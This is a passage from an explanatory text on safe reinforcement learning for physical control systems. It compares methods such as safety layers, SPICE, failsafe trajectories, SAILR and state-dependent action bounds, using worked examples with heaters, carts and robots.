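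If the room had a second heater by the window with half the effect, g would be (0.0002, 0.0001). The layer would then correct an excess of 0.05 °C by cutting the first heater by 200 watts and the second by 100 watts. It cuts more from the heater with the greater effect because this removes the excess with the smallest sum of squared changes.

This formula is correct only if at most one limit is active, that is, requires a correction in the exact solution. Suppose the agent controls heaters in two separate rooms, and its action would take one room 0.04 °C over its limit and the other 0.02 °C over. The layer reduces only the first heater's power, so the second room still overheats. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* argues that the assumption is reasonable for an object avoiding walls, since usually only one wall is closest, and reports that corners caused no trouble in its tests.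 If several limits can be active at once, a designer can train one model on the combined limit, such as the distance to the nearest of two walls, or use a general solver for the full problem.

The layer had zero violations in the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode, across ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks. In these tasks, the agent steered a ball or a spaceship inside a bounded region. The count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied data for the model, each of which ended at a time limit or a violation. An engineer without existing logs would have to collect such data on the machine, probably with a backup controller ready to take over.

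When the model was trained on episodes that held one random action throughout, instead of choosing a new one at every step, it predicted more accurately but the layer protected the agent less well. An engineer therefore cannot judge the layer by prediction error alone.

### Dead ends

A one-step check can be correct about the next step and still let the machine crash. A cart moving at 10 m/s whose brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is 6 metres from a wall, it will crash whatever the agent does. But it travels at most about a metre in the next 0.1 seconds unless it accelerates very hard, so it passes a check that covers only that interval.

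Even with the brakes fully on, the cart hits the wall 0.74 seconds later at 6.3 m/s. The braking passes seven checks in a row. The eighth predicts a collision, but by then the wall is about 20 centimetres away and no correction helps. If the cart were still moving at 10 m/s half a metre from the wall, a formula for stopping it from reaching the wall in the next 0.1 seconds would give a deceleration of 100 m/s², twenty times what the brakes can deliver.

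In a dead-end state like this, the system has not yet broken a limit, but every sequence of actions leads to a violation. The safe set excludes such states. For the cart, a state is in the safe set if the distance to the wall is at least v²/10.

The safety layer also has trouble with moving objects, because its model predicts no change when the action is zero. That works for the heater if we measure power from the steady level, but a cart moving at 10 m/s with zero acceleration still covers a metre every 0.1 seconds. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* handles inertia by setting its limits short of the real ones. In its spaceship tasks, the layer starts to correct the agent 0.05 units from a wall, in a corridor one unit wide. This was enough for those ships, but a fixed gap works badly for a faster machine. The cart needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s but only 10 centimetres from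 1 m/s, so a gap that protects it at top speed would keep it far from the wall even at low speed.

### Several steps ahead

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, extend the check to H steps. Their method, SPICE, accepts an action only if some sequence of later actions keeps the system within its limits over that horizon. It works backwards from the limits to find which actions qualify.

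A *weakest precondition* is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a required result. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In SPICE, the program is a learned model of the machine, and the required result is that every state up to the horizon stays within the limits.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a car whose speed must not exceed 1. Its speed changes by v′ = v + 0.1a + ε, where a is the acceleration and the error ε lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The car is now at 0.9, and the horizon is two steps. Because the worst error adds 0.01 at each step, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy:

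0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

The first line gives a₀ ≤ 0.9, and the second gives a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the agent proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE changes it as little as possible. Anderson and colleagues give the answer as 0.8, which is correct if the car cannot brake at the second step. If it can, a₀ = 0.9 is also acceptable, provided a₁ ≤ −0.1.

For a real machine, SPICE learns a model from data, then approximates it near the current state with a linear model whose error is bounded. The permitted region may consist of several simple pieces, such as the areas on either side of an obstacle. To keep the calculation fast, SPICE requires the whole plan to stay within one piece. This can rule out a safe plan that crosses from one piece to another, though overlapping pieces reduce the problem.

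If the learned model's error exceeds its bound with probability at most δ at each step, the system is still safe after i steps within the horizon with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 0.001 and five steps, that is 99.5%. But training takes many more steps, and if each error beyond the bound caused a violation, a run of 1,000 steps would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one.

The horizon also has to be long enough. With five steps of 0.1 seconds, the cart would still pass the check 6 metres from the wall, because braking keeps it off the wall for the next half second. Catching every dead end at 10 m/s requires a horizon close to the two seconds the cart takes to stop. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model is accurate only near the current state, which limits how far ahead they can look.

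Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with two other methods on ten simulated control problems. Based on violation ratios averaged across the problems, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than constrained policy optimisation, which limits expected cost, and 73% fewer than a method that uses a neural network to predict long-term danger. Results varied widely between problems. SPICE had 6 violations on a mountain-car problem, compared with 2,389 for the neural predictor, but 286 on a problem called "acc", where the predictor had 137. Anderson and colleagues suggest that SPICE's linear approximation and short horizon may explain the cases where it did worse. SPICE has no model when training begins, so the initial random policy runs unchecked.

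### Keeping a way to stop

The verifier can also avoid dead ends without a longer horizon, by requiring that after each action a backup controller can still bring the machine to a state where it can stay safely. The cart's backup is full braking, which needs 10 metres to stop it from 10 m/s. If the cart is moving at that speed 11.5 metres from the wall, the agent may coast for 0.1 seconds, because 10.5 metres will remain. It may not then coast for another 0.1 seconds, because that would leave only 9.5 metres.

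Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this principle to robots moving among obstacles and people. At every time step, the verifier:

1. Plans one step of the agent's intended movement.
2. Adds a complete *failsafe trajectory*, a manoeuvre that brings the robot to a stop from wherever that step ends.
3. Calculates all the space the robot could occupy along the way, and all the space the obstacles could reach in the same time.
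4. Lets the robot take the intended step if these spaces never overlap at the same time. Otherwise, the robot follows the failsafe trajectory that passed the previous check.

The robot starts at rest in a safe state. Each approved step leaves it with a stopping manoeuvre that the verifier has already checked, so it always has a safe response if the next check fails. This holds for any number of steps and any agent, however badly trained. The verifier only has to check that the robot can stop, not predict the agent's later actions.

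The verifier needs limits on how everything around the robot can move. If a person may walk at 2 m/s in any direction and a robot arm takes half a second to stop, the verifier must allow for a metre of movement by the person as well as the arm's own movement. The check is therefore conservative when people are near, even if they are walking away.

Frequent emergency stops can strain a robot and waste time, so Thumm and colleagues also check the agent's whole action before it starts. If the action would trigger a stop partway through, one variant tries random replacements, and the other shortens the planned movement so that it ends clear of the obstacle. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a person, both variants cut stops from 2.5% of the agent's steps to about 0.25%. Random replacement worked less well in the simulated navigation tasks because it often failed to find an acceptable action.

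The method depends on a stopped robot being safe, which was not always true in one of the navigation tasks. The robot had to press the right button, but that button could become a wrong one while the robot was touching it. Standing still then counted as a violation, so Thumm and colleagues had to leave the rule against touching wrong buttons out of the check.

An engineer can also calculate the safe set before training and then check only whether each action keeps the machine inside it. For the cart, this calculation takes one line of algebra. For a machine with many joints or uncertain dynamics, finding one reliable stopping manoeuvre is often easier than finding every state from which some manoeuvre works. A check based on that one manoeuvre may reject actions from which a better one could have recovered.

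### Comparing an action with the backup

A designer may have a backup controller that usually works but no proof that it always does. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use such a controller in a method called SAILR. It estimates the probability of a failure if the machine takes action a now and then follows the backup. Write this as F(s, a), and write F(s, backup) for the probability if the backup acts from the start. As with rewards, discounting makes later failures count for less. SAILR hands control to the backup when

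F(s, a) − F(s, backup) > η

where η is a small threshold. The difference is an *advantage*, the usual name for how much an action changes an expected total compared with a policy. Here a larger advantage means greater danger.

For the cart at 10.5 metres, braking at once avoids the crash, but coasting for 0.1 seconds makes it certain. The difference between the two is large, so the backup takes over. At 6 metres, the cart crashes either way, so the difference is close to zero. If the threshold is slightly higher than that difference, the agent keeps control.

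Wagener and colleagues see this as a strength, because a rule that rejected every action with a high probability of failure would block the agent even in states where the backup cannot help. Their rule also always permits something, since at least one action is always estimated to be no riskier than the backup. But the estimate covers only whether the cart crashes, not how fast. At 6 metres, the agent may coast into the wall at 10 m/s when braking would have reduced the speed to 6.3 m/s. The faster crash has 2.5 times the energy, which could decide whether the cart is repairable. To prevent this, a designer could keep the backup in control whenever a crash is likely.

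The guarantee compares the agent with the backup. If F were exact and η zero, the supervised agent would be no more likely to fail than the backup alone. In general, its probability of failure is at most

F(start, backup) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and σ measures how far the estimate can fall short of a cautious one. The backup has to be reliable from the states where training episodes begin, but it needn't be able to rescue the machine from everywhere. If several backups are available, SAILR can combine them by using the lowest of their estimated probabilities for each action.

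The tests used two simulated robots. One had to circle quickly inside a narrow region, and the other had to run while keeping a body part within a set range of heights. SAILR produced far fewer unsafe episodes during training than the constrained methods it was compared with. The backup for the running robot was a reset, but a real robot cannot be reset in mid-fall.

### Handing over when the state is unfamiliar

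A verifier can also check only the state, not the proposed action. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) does this for communication networks in which data packets wait in queues. Queues can grow without limit, and a neural network tends to act badly at queue lengths it has never encountered. Its bad decisions make the queues longer, which takes it even further from the states it has encountered.

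The agent has full control while the queues stay inside a finite set of states, the learning region. As soon as they leave it, a known stable policy takes over until they return. One such policy, MaxWeight, multiplies each queue's length by the current capacity of its link and serves the queue with the largest product. If one queue has 6 packets and can send 2, and another has 3 and can send 5, MaxWeight serves the second, because 15 is greater than 12.

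The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number that grows with queue length. Under the stable policy, this number falls on average when the queues are long enough. The agent can make it rise inside the learning region, but only by a limited amount per step, because only so many packets can arrive. The stable policy therefore always brings the queues back into the region, and their long-run average length stays finite however the agent behaves there.

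This check is simple because a long queue can be shortened later. Wigmore and colleagues don't need to predict the effect of each action, and they can let the agent make mistakes as long as the backup repairs them afterwards. But a finite average queue length is weaker than a hard limit, since it doesn't guarantee that a buffer for 1,000 packets will never overflow. The cart would have to be handed over to the backup before it entered a dead end, so the boundary of the learning region would have to depend on the cart's speed and allow for the distance it covers before the next check.

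### Blending the agent with the backup

All these methods can change the action suddenly when a check fails. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, instead mix the agent's action with a safe one:

executed action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is zero when there is little risk and rises towards 1 as risk increases. The mixture also reduces exploration near danger, because it multiplies the standard deviation of the agent's noise by 1 − λ. Annealing lowers the noise as training proceeds, whereas this method lowers it only when the machine is close to a limit.

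To choose λ, Cao and colleagues estimate how far each action would leave the machine from its limit. Let m be the average margin under the agent's noisy actions, s the standard deviation of that margin, and M the margin under the safe action. If β is the number of standard deviations that matches the accepted risk, the smallest sufficient weight is approximately

λ = (βs − m)/(M − m + βs)

limited to values between 0 and 1. In the medicine room at 27.9 °C, suppose the agent chooses 1,690 watts on average with a standard deviation of 100 watts. After ten minutes the room would be 0.02 °C below the limit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 °C, so there is a 16% chance of a violation. The safe action, switching the heater off, would leave a margin of about 0.36 °C. To reduce the chance to 5%, β must be 1.645, and λ comes to about 0.035. The average power falls only to about 1,630 watts.

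A 5% chance every ten minutes is far too high for a room of medicines, so a designer would choose a much smaller chance or add a hard check, which the method allows.

Blending also assumes that the margin changes roughly linearly between the two actions. That is true of the heater but not always of a vehicle. If the agent steers left around a post and the backup steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle into the post. Cao and colleagues note that a mixture of two commands within the motor's range stays within that range, but this doesn't make the mixture safe.

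### When the model, the sensors or the backup controller are wrong

The methods promise different things, and each promise depends on different knowledge:

| Verifier | What it needs | What it offers if that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person or trained classifier | Recognisable examples of danger | No formal guarantee |
| Safety layer | Recorded single steps | Limits hold for the next step if only one is active |
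| SPICE | A learned model and a bound on its error | Limits hold up to the horizon with a known probability |
| Failsafe trajectories | Limits on all movement, and a safe way to stop | Limits hold at every step |
| SAILR | A backup and an estimate of its failures | Failures are nearly as rare as under the backup |
| Handover in queues | A stable policy | Average queue length stays finite |
| Blending | A safe action and an estimate of the margin | The chance of a violation stays near a chosen level |

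Small model errors matter most when the verifier moves an action exactly to the limit. In the earlier example, the safety layer set the heater to 1,790 watts because its model predicted that the room would reach 28 °C. If each extra watt warms the room by 0.00025 °C instead of 0.0002, the room reaches 28.025 °C. Lowering the limit in the calculation to 27.95 °C adds a margin for this error. The layer then allows 1,540 watts, and the room reaches only about 27.96 °C despite the wrong coefficient.

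SAILR's bound is sensitive to small errors. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies them by 100. If the estimated probabilities of failure may be wrong by 0.001 in either direction, σ can rise by 0.00199, which adds nearly 20 percentage points to the bound. The actual risk may be much lower, but the theorem can no longer guarantee a failure rate below 1%.

Sensor errors affect every automatic check that uses the measured state. If a thermometer reads 27.8 °C when the room is at 27.9, a check will approve too much heating even if its model is correct. An obstacle that the sensors cannot detect is worse, because the calculation omits it. In their navigation tests, Thumm and colleagues gave the verifier the exact position of every obstacle, because one obstacle could hide another from the robot's laser sensor. They note that a verifier could instead allow for everything that might be hidden,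 though it would then reject more actions.

The backup controller needs to be checked just as carefully. On a sunny afternoon, switching off the heater won't keep the medicine room cool enough, so the backup controller must also be able to cool it. In a queueing network, a policy that is stable for ordinary traffic cannot stop the queues from growing if packets arrive faster than the network can carry them.

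A robust margin allows for the worst error within a stated range. Suppose the cart's brakes may deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5, they may respond 0.1 seconds late, and the distance sensor may read 0.2 metres too high. Braking from 10 m/s then takes up to 12.5 metres, the delay adds up to 1 metre, and the sensor error adds up to 0.2. If the verifier requires a measured distance of at least 13.7 metres, the cart can stop in time under any combination of these errors.

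Such a margin restricts the plan more as the horizon grows. In the car example from SPICE, the error can add 0.01 to the speed at every step. Over ten steps it can add 0.1, which is the entire gap between the present speed of 0.9 and the limit of 1, so the plan allows no net acceleration over those steps. This is more cautious than necessary because the calculation fixes the later actions in advance, while a real car would measure its speed again and correct it along the way.

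A margin also doesn't protect against errors outside its range. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² and the other two errors are at their worst, the cart that began braking 13.7 metres from the wall hits it at 5 m/s. An engineer who set the range from tests on a dry floor would have no reason to expect this collision on a wet one.

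## How do state-dependent action bounds work?

State-dependent action bounds set the allowed range before the agent chooses an action, whereas a verifier checks each action the agent proposes. With the medicine room at 27.9 °C on a 15 °C day, the heater's range would be 0 to 1,790 watts, the same upper limit that the safety layer calculated. With the room at 20 °C, it would be the full 0 to 2,000 watts. The bounds in this section follow a fixed rule that the designer chooses before training.

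A neural network's output usually has the same range in every state, but the range of allowed actions changes with the state, so the designer has to fit the output to that range. There are several ways to do this, and the choice affects how well the agent learns.

### Rescaling the output

De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen (2022), in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, let the network produce a number x between −1 and 1 in every state. They then stretch or shrink that interval to fit the allowed range. If the range runs from L(s) to U(s), the linear version is

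a = L(s) + (U(s) − L(s)) · (x + 1)/2

For a range from −2 to 5, an output of 0.5 lies three quarters of the way along, so the action is −2 + 7 × 0.75 = 3.25.

With this formula, the action for a given output shifts whenever the bounds do. An output of 0 means 1,000 watts in the medicine room at 20 °C but 895 watts at 27.9 °C. This is awkward if one action has a special role, such as zero torque for a pendulum balanced upright. The anchored version therefore ties the output 0 to a fixed action a₀ and rescales each side separately:

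a = a₀ + (U(s) − a₀) · x if x is 0 or more

a = a₀ + (a₀ − L(s)) · x if x is below 0

With a₀ = 0 and the same range, an output of 0.5 now gives 2.5, and −0.5 gives −1. The anchor has to lie inside the range in every state. An anchor of 1,500 watts would fail in the medicine room, because the upper bound falls to 1,300 watts when the room reaches 28 °C.

Ordinary exploration noise could push x past 1 and the action past its bound. De Cooman and colleagues avoid this by drawing x from a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1. Random actions then stay within the bounds too, and they vary less when the range is narrow. With the linear formula, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in x is 100 watts when the range is 2,000 watts wide, but only 5 watts when it is 100 watts wide.

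The learning algorithm needs no other change. The replay buffer stores x instead of a, so the agent treats the rescaling as part of how the machine responds. As long as the range is wider than zero, each x corresponds to exactly one allowed action. The agent therefore still faces a Markov decision process, and its best policy is the best one that stays within the bounds.

### The simulated highway

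De Cooman and colleagues tested rescaling on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent chooses a target speed and a target position across the road, and conventional controllers steer and brake to reach them. The upper bound on speed comes from the distance the car needs to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead if both brake as hard as they can:

U = √(v² + 2b(d − d_safe))

Here v is the speed of the vehicle ahead, d the gap to it, d_safe the smallest acceptable gap and b the strongest braking, assumed to be the same for both vehicles. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away and moving at 20 m/s, b is 5 m/s² and d_safe is 10 metres. The bound is then √700, or about 26.5 m/s. If both vehicles brake fully, the one ahead stops after 40 metres and the agent's car after 70, which leaves the required 10 metres between them.

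The formula also assumes that the car reacts instantly. With a half-second delay, it would travel another 13 metres before braking and hit the stopped vehicle at nearly 6 m/s.

De Cooman and colleagues trained agents with the linear and anchored formulas, along with an agent without bounds that learned about danger only from penalties. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The agents with bounds never crashed, even at the start, and their performance levelled off after about 200,000 steps. The agents without bounds took about 800,000 steps to level off and never stopped crashing completely.

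The plots for these results show evaluation episodes, which measure the policy at intervals during training, not the episodes in which the agent explores. Exploration should be equally safe because the same bounds apply, but the plots do not show this directly. The simulator was also an easy test of the bounds, because the other vehicles followed fixed rules without randomness.

Much of the fourfold gain probably comes from the knowledge built into the bounds. They encode which lanes are occupied and how fast the agent may approach another car, whereas the other agent must learn this by crashing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether rescaling imposes those limits better than, say, a safety layer.

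Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, criticise rescaling because it enforces the bounds in the environment instead of changing the agent's behaviour directly. They add that it does not necessarily speed up learning. The highway result shows that it can, but De Cooman and colleagues' pendulum experiment supports this second point. Bounds that steadied the pendulum near the top raised early rewards but did not speed up convergence. The agent without bounds learned this easy task quickly anyway, while the bounded agents needed extra time to learn what their outputs did as the bounds changed.

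Similar bounds did speed up learning in a simulated moon landing, where early attempts mostly ended in a crash or far from the landing zone. The bounds switched on the main engine when the craft fell too fast and a side engine when it tilted too far. Bounds seem to help most when an agent would otherwise use much of its training on failures the designer could have predicted.

### Clipping the action

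Di Natale and colleagues leave the network's output in the machine's own units and cut off whatever lies outside the bounds:

a = min(max(output + noise, L(s)), U(s))

An output inside the range passes unchanged, so it produces the same action in every state whose range includes it. For a range from −2 to 5, outputs of 6 and 60 both become 5. The actor then gets no signal that 60 is further outside the range than 6. Di Natale and colleagues correct this by adding a term to the actor's update.

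They tested the method on a simulated bedroom, where −1 means no heating and 1 means full heating. Their upper bound gradually forces the heating off when the room is too warm:

U(T) = 1 − 2 · [(T − T_max − m)/(n − m)]²

T is the room temperature and T_max is the highest comfortable temperature. The fraction in brackets cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the bound starts to tighten m degrees above T_max and allows no heating at n degrees or more above it. A matching lower bound forces the heating on when the room is too cold.

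Suppose T_max is 24 °C, m is 0 and n is 1. At 24.5 °C the fraction is 0.5, so the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, which limits heating to 75% of full power. At 24.8 °C the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.8² = −0.28, or 36% of full power. At 25 °C and above, the heating stays off.

This bound takes effect only once the room is too warm. It saves training time by stopping the agent from exploring heating in an overheated room, but it doesn't prevent the room from leaving the comfortable range. For the medicine room, the designer would have to make the bound tighten before the temperature reached 28 °C.

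The fastest agents with clipping matched two conventional rule-based controllers after 29 days of simulated data. Agents without bounds needed roughly 200 days, so clipping made learning up to six or seven times faster. Agents generally learned faster with tighter bounds.

The best scores over the first 500 days are less clear-cut. The reward is minus the sum of discomfort and weighted energy use, so a score closer to zero is better. The table includes agents trained with reward shaping, which here subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent chooses an action outside the bounds. In all these rows, m is 0.

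| Distance beyond the comfort range at which the bound is tightest (n) | Clipping | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | −2.85 | −2.58 |
| 0.5 °C | −2.58 | −2.44 |
| 0.25 °C | −2.51 | −2.37 |
| 0.1 °C | −2.46 | −3.69 |

Two agents without bounds scored −2.64 and −2.75, so the loosest bounds did worse than no bounds. Another loose setting, with m at 0.5 and n at 1, scored −2.83. One of the reward-shaping agents had the best score, −2.37, but reward shaping failed to converge with the tightest bounds. When it converged, it took two to three times as long as clipping.

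The two agents without bounds differed only in their random seed, yet their scores were 0.11 apart. Di Natale and colleagues report only one score for each other setting, so chance may explain the smaller differences, including the apparent harm from loose bounds. They also note that agents without bounds come close to the best possible performance after much longer training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that bounds speed up early learning than that they improve the final controller.

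### When one action limits another

Separate ranges work poorly when the limit on one action depends on another. Suppose two 2,000-watt heaters share a circuit that can carry 3,000 watts. A range of 0 to 1,500 watts for each heater protects the circuit but also rules out running one at 2,000 watts and the other at 1,000, which the circuit could carry.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, handle such cases with *continuous action masking*. When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, masking removes the forbidden ones, as Sharifi and colleagues did with lane changes. Continuous actions cannot be listed, so Stolz and colleagues fit the agent's choices to the whole allowed region. This region must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed actions stays inside it.

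Their *ray mask* draws a line from the centre c of the allowed region through the agent's proposal a. If the edge of the allowed region is a distance d₁ along that line, and the edge of the full range is a distance d₂, the executed action is

c + (d₁/d₂) · (a − c)

If the centre is 1,000 watts for each heater, the ray mask reduces a proposal of full power for both to 1,500 watts each, and a proposal of 1,600 watts each to 1,300. A safety layer would move both proposals to 1,500 watts each, but the ray mask keeps them distinct. However, the ray mask also changes proposals that were already allowed, so 1,300 watts each becomes 1,150.

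The *generator mask* has the agent choose numbers from which it builds an allowed action. For the two heaters, the agent could choose x, y and z, each between −1 and 1:

first heater = 1,000 + 500x + 500z

second heater = 1,000 + 500y − 500z

The total is 2,000 + 500x + 500y, which never exceeds 3,000 watts. It also never falls below 1,000 watts, so the agent cannot switch both heaters off. Regions built this way, called zonotopes, are symmetric about their centre, so excluding the corner where both heaters run at full power also excludes the corner where both are off. A designer could move the centre to allow both heaters to be off, but would then lose other allowed actions.

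Stolz and colleagues tested the masks on four simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy method. One task was to stabilise a drone with two rotors. The sum of their thrusts lifts the drone and the difference turns it, so the limits on the two rotors depend on each other. When the researchers tried to compute a separate range for each rotor, they often found no solution.

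The masks did clearly better when the agent had to steer around an obstacle to reach a goal. The average return after training was 19 with the generator mask and −20 with the ray mask, compared with −60 for replacing disallowed actions with random allowed ones and −71 for ordinary PPO. On the two-rotor drone, however, random replacement scored −0.25, about the same as the masks.

Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking beats replacement when the allowed region isn't too small. The allowed region covered about 70% of the full range in the steering task but only 28% for the two-rotor drone. Their experiment with a simulated walking robot doesn't fit this explanation. Only about 8% of the robot's actions were allowed, yet the ray mask averaged 1,942 and replacement averaged 235.

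Masking also takes more computation. Training on the steering task took about 3 minutes with ordinary PPO, 42 with the generator mask and 52 with the ray mask, mainly because the program had to calculate the allowed region at each step. On a real machine, this calculation would have to finish before the next action was due.

### Truncating the distribution

PPO and soft actor-critic usually choose an action by drawing from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the state. A designer can truncate this distribution, which means removing the part outside the bounds and scaling up the rest. If p(a) is the original probability density and F(a) the probability of drawing a value below a, the new density inside the bounds is

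p(a) / [F(U) − F(L)]

In the medicine room at 27.9 °C, suppose the agent's distribution has a mean of 1,990 watts and a standard deviation of 100 watts, so that 2.3% of the distribution lies below the bound of 1,790 watts. Clipping would run the heater at 1,790 watts about 98% of the time. Truncation would multiply the density below the bound by 44 and draw every action from that range, and the average draw would be about 1,753 watts.

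The learning algorithm must account for that factor of 44, because it uses the probability of each action to update the policy. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, show that if the algorithm uses the original probabilities instead, it assigns very low probabilities to actions that the agent takes all the time, and the update may push the policy in the wrong direction.

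They compared the two approaches on two steering tasks and a drone, with ten runs per algorithm. In the steering tasks, agents that used the original probabilities struggled or failed to learn. Agents that used exact probabilities for simple ranges did well in the two-dimensional steering task and on the drone. There were exceptions. In one drone experiment, for example, the original probabilities did slightly better than the approximations for more complicated regions. The 2024 paper had also used the original probabilities in its own version of truncation, and still got scores close to those of the other masks on both drones.

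For a simple range, a formula produces a truncated draw directly. For other shapes, the program can draw from the original distribution until a value falls inside the allowed region, which would take 44 attempts on average in the heater example. In Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff's method, the program stops after 100 failed attempts and switches to a slower random walk that stays inside the region.

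### When the allowed actions have gaps

*Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023), a master's thesis, gives the example of a drone that takes steps of fixed length. An obstacle straight ahead may leave a free path on either side. The directions open to the drone then form separate intervals, which a single lower and upper bound cannot describe.

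A vehicle may be able to pass an obstacle safely by moving 0.5 to 2 metres to the left or right. Rescaling the agent's output linearly to the full range from 2 metres left to 2 metres right would turn an output of 0 into driving straight at the obstacle. In highway driving, De Cooman and colleagues avoided this by using only the safe interval nearest to the car. This keeps the car safe, but if the nearest interval leads behind a slow lorry, the agent cannot choose the other side until the traffic or its own position changes.

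Truncation can in principle cover both sides. The program picks an interval with probability proportional to the share of the original distribution inside it, then draws an action within that interval. If the vehicle's distribution has a mean of 0.2 metres to the right and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the vehicle passes on the right about 60% of the time and on the left about 40%. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff derive this method but leave testing it in reinforcement learning to future work.

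*Action mapping*, which Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, developed into a full training method, does have experimental support. It needs a feasibility model, which is a program that judges whether an action is allowed in a given state. Training has two stages:

1. A generator network takes a state and random numbers as input and produces actions. The feasibility model judges them, and training pushes the generator to produce every allowed action equally often and other actions as rarely as possible.
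2. The agent learns the task by choosing the generator's input instead of choosing the action itself.

Passing on the left and passing on the right may be very different actions, but inputs that are close together can produce them. Ordinary exploration noise can therefore switch the agent between them, so it is less likely to get stuck on the worse route.

In one simulated test, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target among up to 20 obstacles. Action mapping learned much faster than ordinary PPO. Its final performance was also slightly better than that of *projection*, which moves each disallowed action to the nearest allowed one. It had fewer violations than projection too. The generator still produced some disallowed actions, but replacing these with "do not move" eliminated the violations and gave the best performance.

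The other test used a simulated aircraft that flew at constant speed and so could not stop. Its feasibility model was only approximate, and action mapping beat projection by a wider margin than in the first test. But Theile and colleagues trained only three agents per setting, and they say the method gives no strict safety guarantee. A machine that can break would still need a hard check on the generator's output.

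The best method may also depend on whether the agent meets the gaps during training. Grams compared penalties, projection, replacement and several kinds of masking in an obstacle-avoidance task. When obstacles appeared only after training, the only effective method was to divide the action range into a list of discrete actions and mask the blocked ones. This is probably because such an agent has learned a value for every action in the list and can take the best one left, whereas an actor outputs only one action. When obstacles were present during training, the best method was projection, masking or one of Grams's own methods, depending on the task.

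### Where valid bounds come from

All these methods can enforce a wrong bound as strictly as a right one. Some bounds are easy to find, such as a motor's maximum torque, which is on its data sheet. Others follow from a short calculation, like the speed limit on the highway. The bedroom rule came from common sense about heating, which was good enough because a mistake would only make the room uncomfortable or waste energy.

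If an action can lead to a dead end, the bounds have to keep the machine in the safe set. Stolz and colleagues start from a set of states, each of which has an action that keeps the system in the set despite any disturbance within a stated range. They then look for the largest region of actions that all lead back into this set. Their calculation uses a linear approximation of the system near its current state and counts the approximation error as part of the disturbance.

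For the cart from the previous section, which must stay at least v²/10 from the wall, the bounds tighten as it gets closer. Suppose it is moving at 10 m/s and its acceleration is updated every 0.1 seconds. At 11.5 metres from the wall, it can accelerate at up to 2.4 m/s². At 10.5 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. Any closer, no available acceleration is safe, so neither rescaling nor clipping can produce a safe action. The designer therefore still needs a fallback for these states, even though they should never occur according to the calculation.

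Stolz and colleagues' calculation needs a model of the machine. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, start with much less, namely one action known to be safe. Their motivation was the cooling of Google's data centres, where running the fans and water flow at very high settings is expensive but generally keeps the air cool enough. They assume that the system is linear:

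next state = A · state + B · action + random noise

The designer estimates the unknown matrices A and B from recorded data. Statistical theory gives a margin of error around the estimates that contains the true values with a chosen probability. An action is allowed only if it keeps the system within every limit under every model in that margin. The method then expands a ball of allowed actions around the one known to be safe.

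In the medicine room at 27.9 °C, suppose the designer knows that 1,290 watts holds the temperature steady and estimates from the data that each extra watt adds 0.0002 °C in ten minutes, with a margin of error of 0.00005. If we ignore random noise, using the estimate alone would allow 500 extra watts, or 1,790 in total. The worst case, 0.00025 °C per watt, allows only 400 extra watts, or 1,690. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data would halve it and raise the bound to about 1,734 watts. The bound would therefore change during training if it were recalculated as new data arrived.

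Lu and colleagues also define a stricter region, from which the agent can choose any sequence of actions without a check at each step. In the medicine room on a 15 °C day, this region would be 0 to 1,300 watts, because a constant 1,300 watts eventually brings the room to 28 °C and no further. The bound of 1,790 watts is safe for one step from 27.9 °C, but not if the heater keeps running at that power.

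Their guarantee holds for one episode with a chosen probability, and they point out that the risk adds up over repeated episodes, much as it does over many steps with SPICE. The calculation also depends on the system being close to linear, so an engineer could trust it more for small changes around a data centre's normal settings than for a robot whose feet keep hitting the ground.

### When the bounds exclude the best action

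If the bounds exclude the best action, more training cannot recover the lost reward, just as it cannot when a verifier wrongly rejects a good action. The loss also doesn't show up in the training data, because the agent never tries the excluded action.

Sometimes the designer accepts this loss. In another pendulum experiment by De Cooman and colleagues, bounds pushed the pendulum away from one side, as if that side were dangerous. The quickest way up from some starting positions was through that side, so the agents with bounds took longer and earned a slightly lower return.

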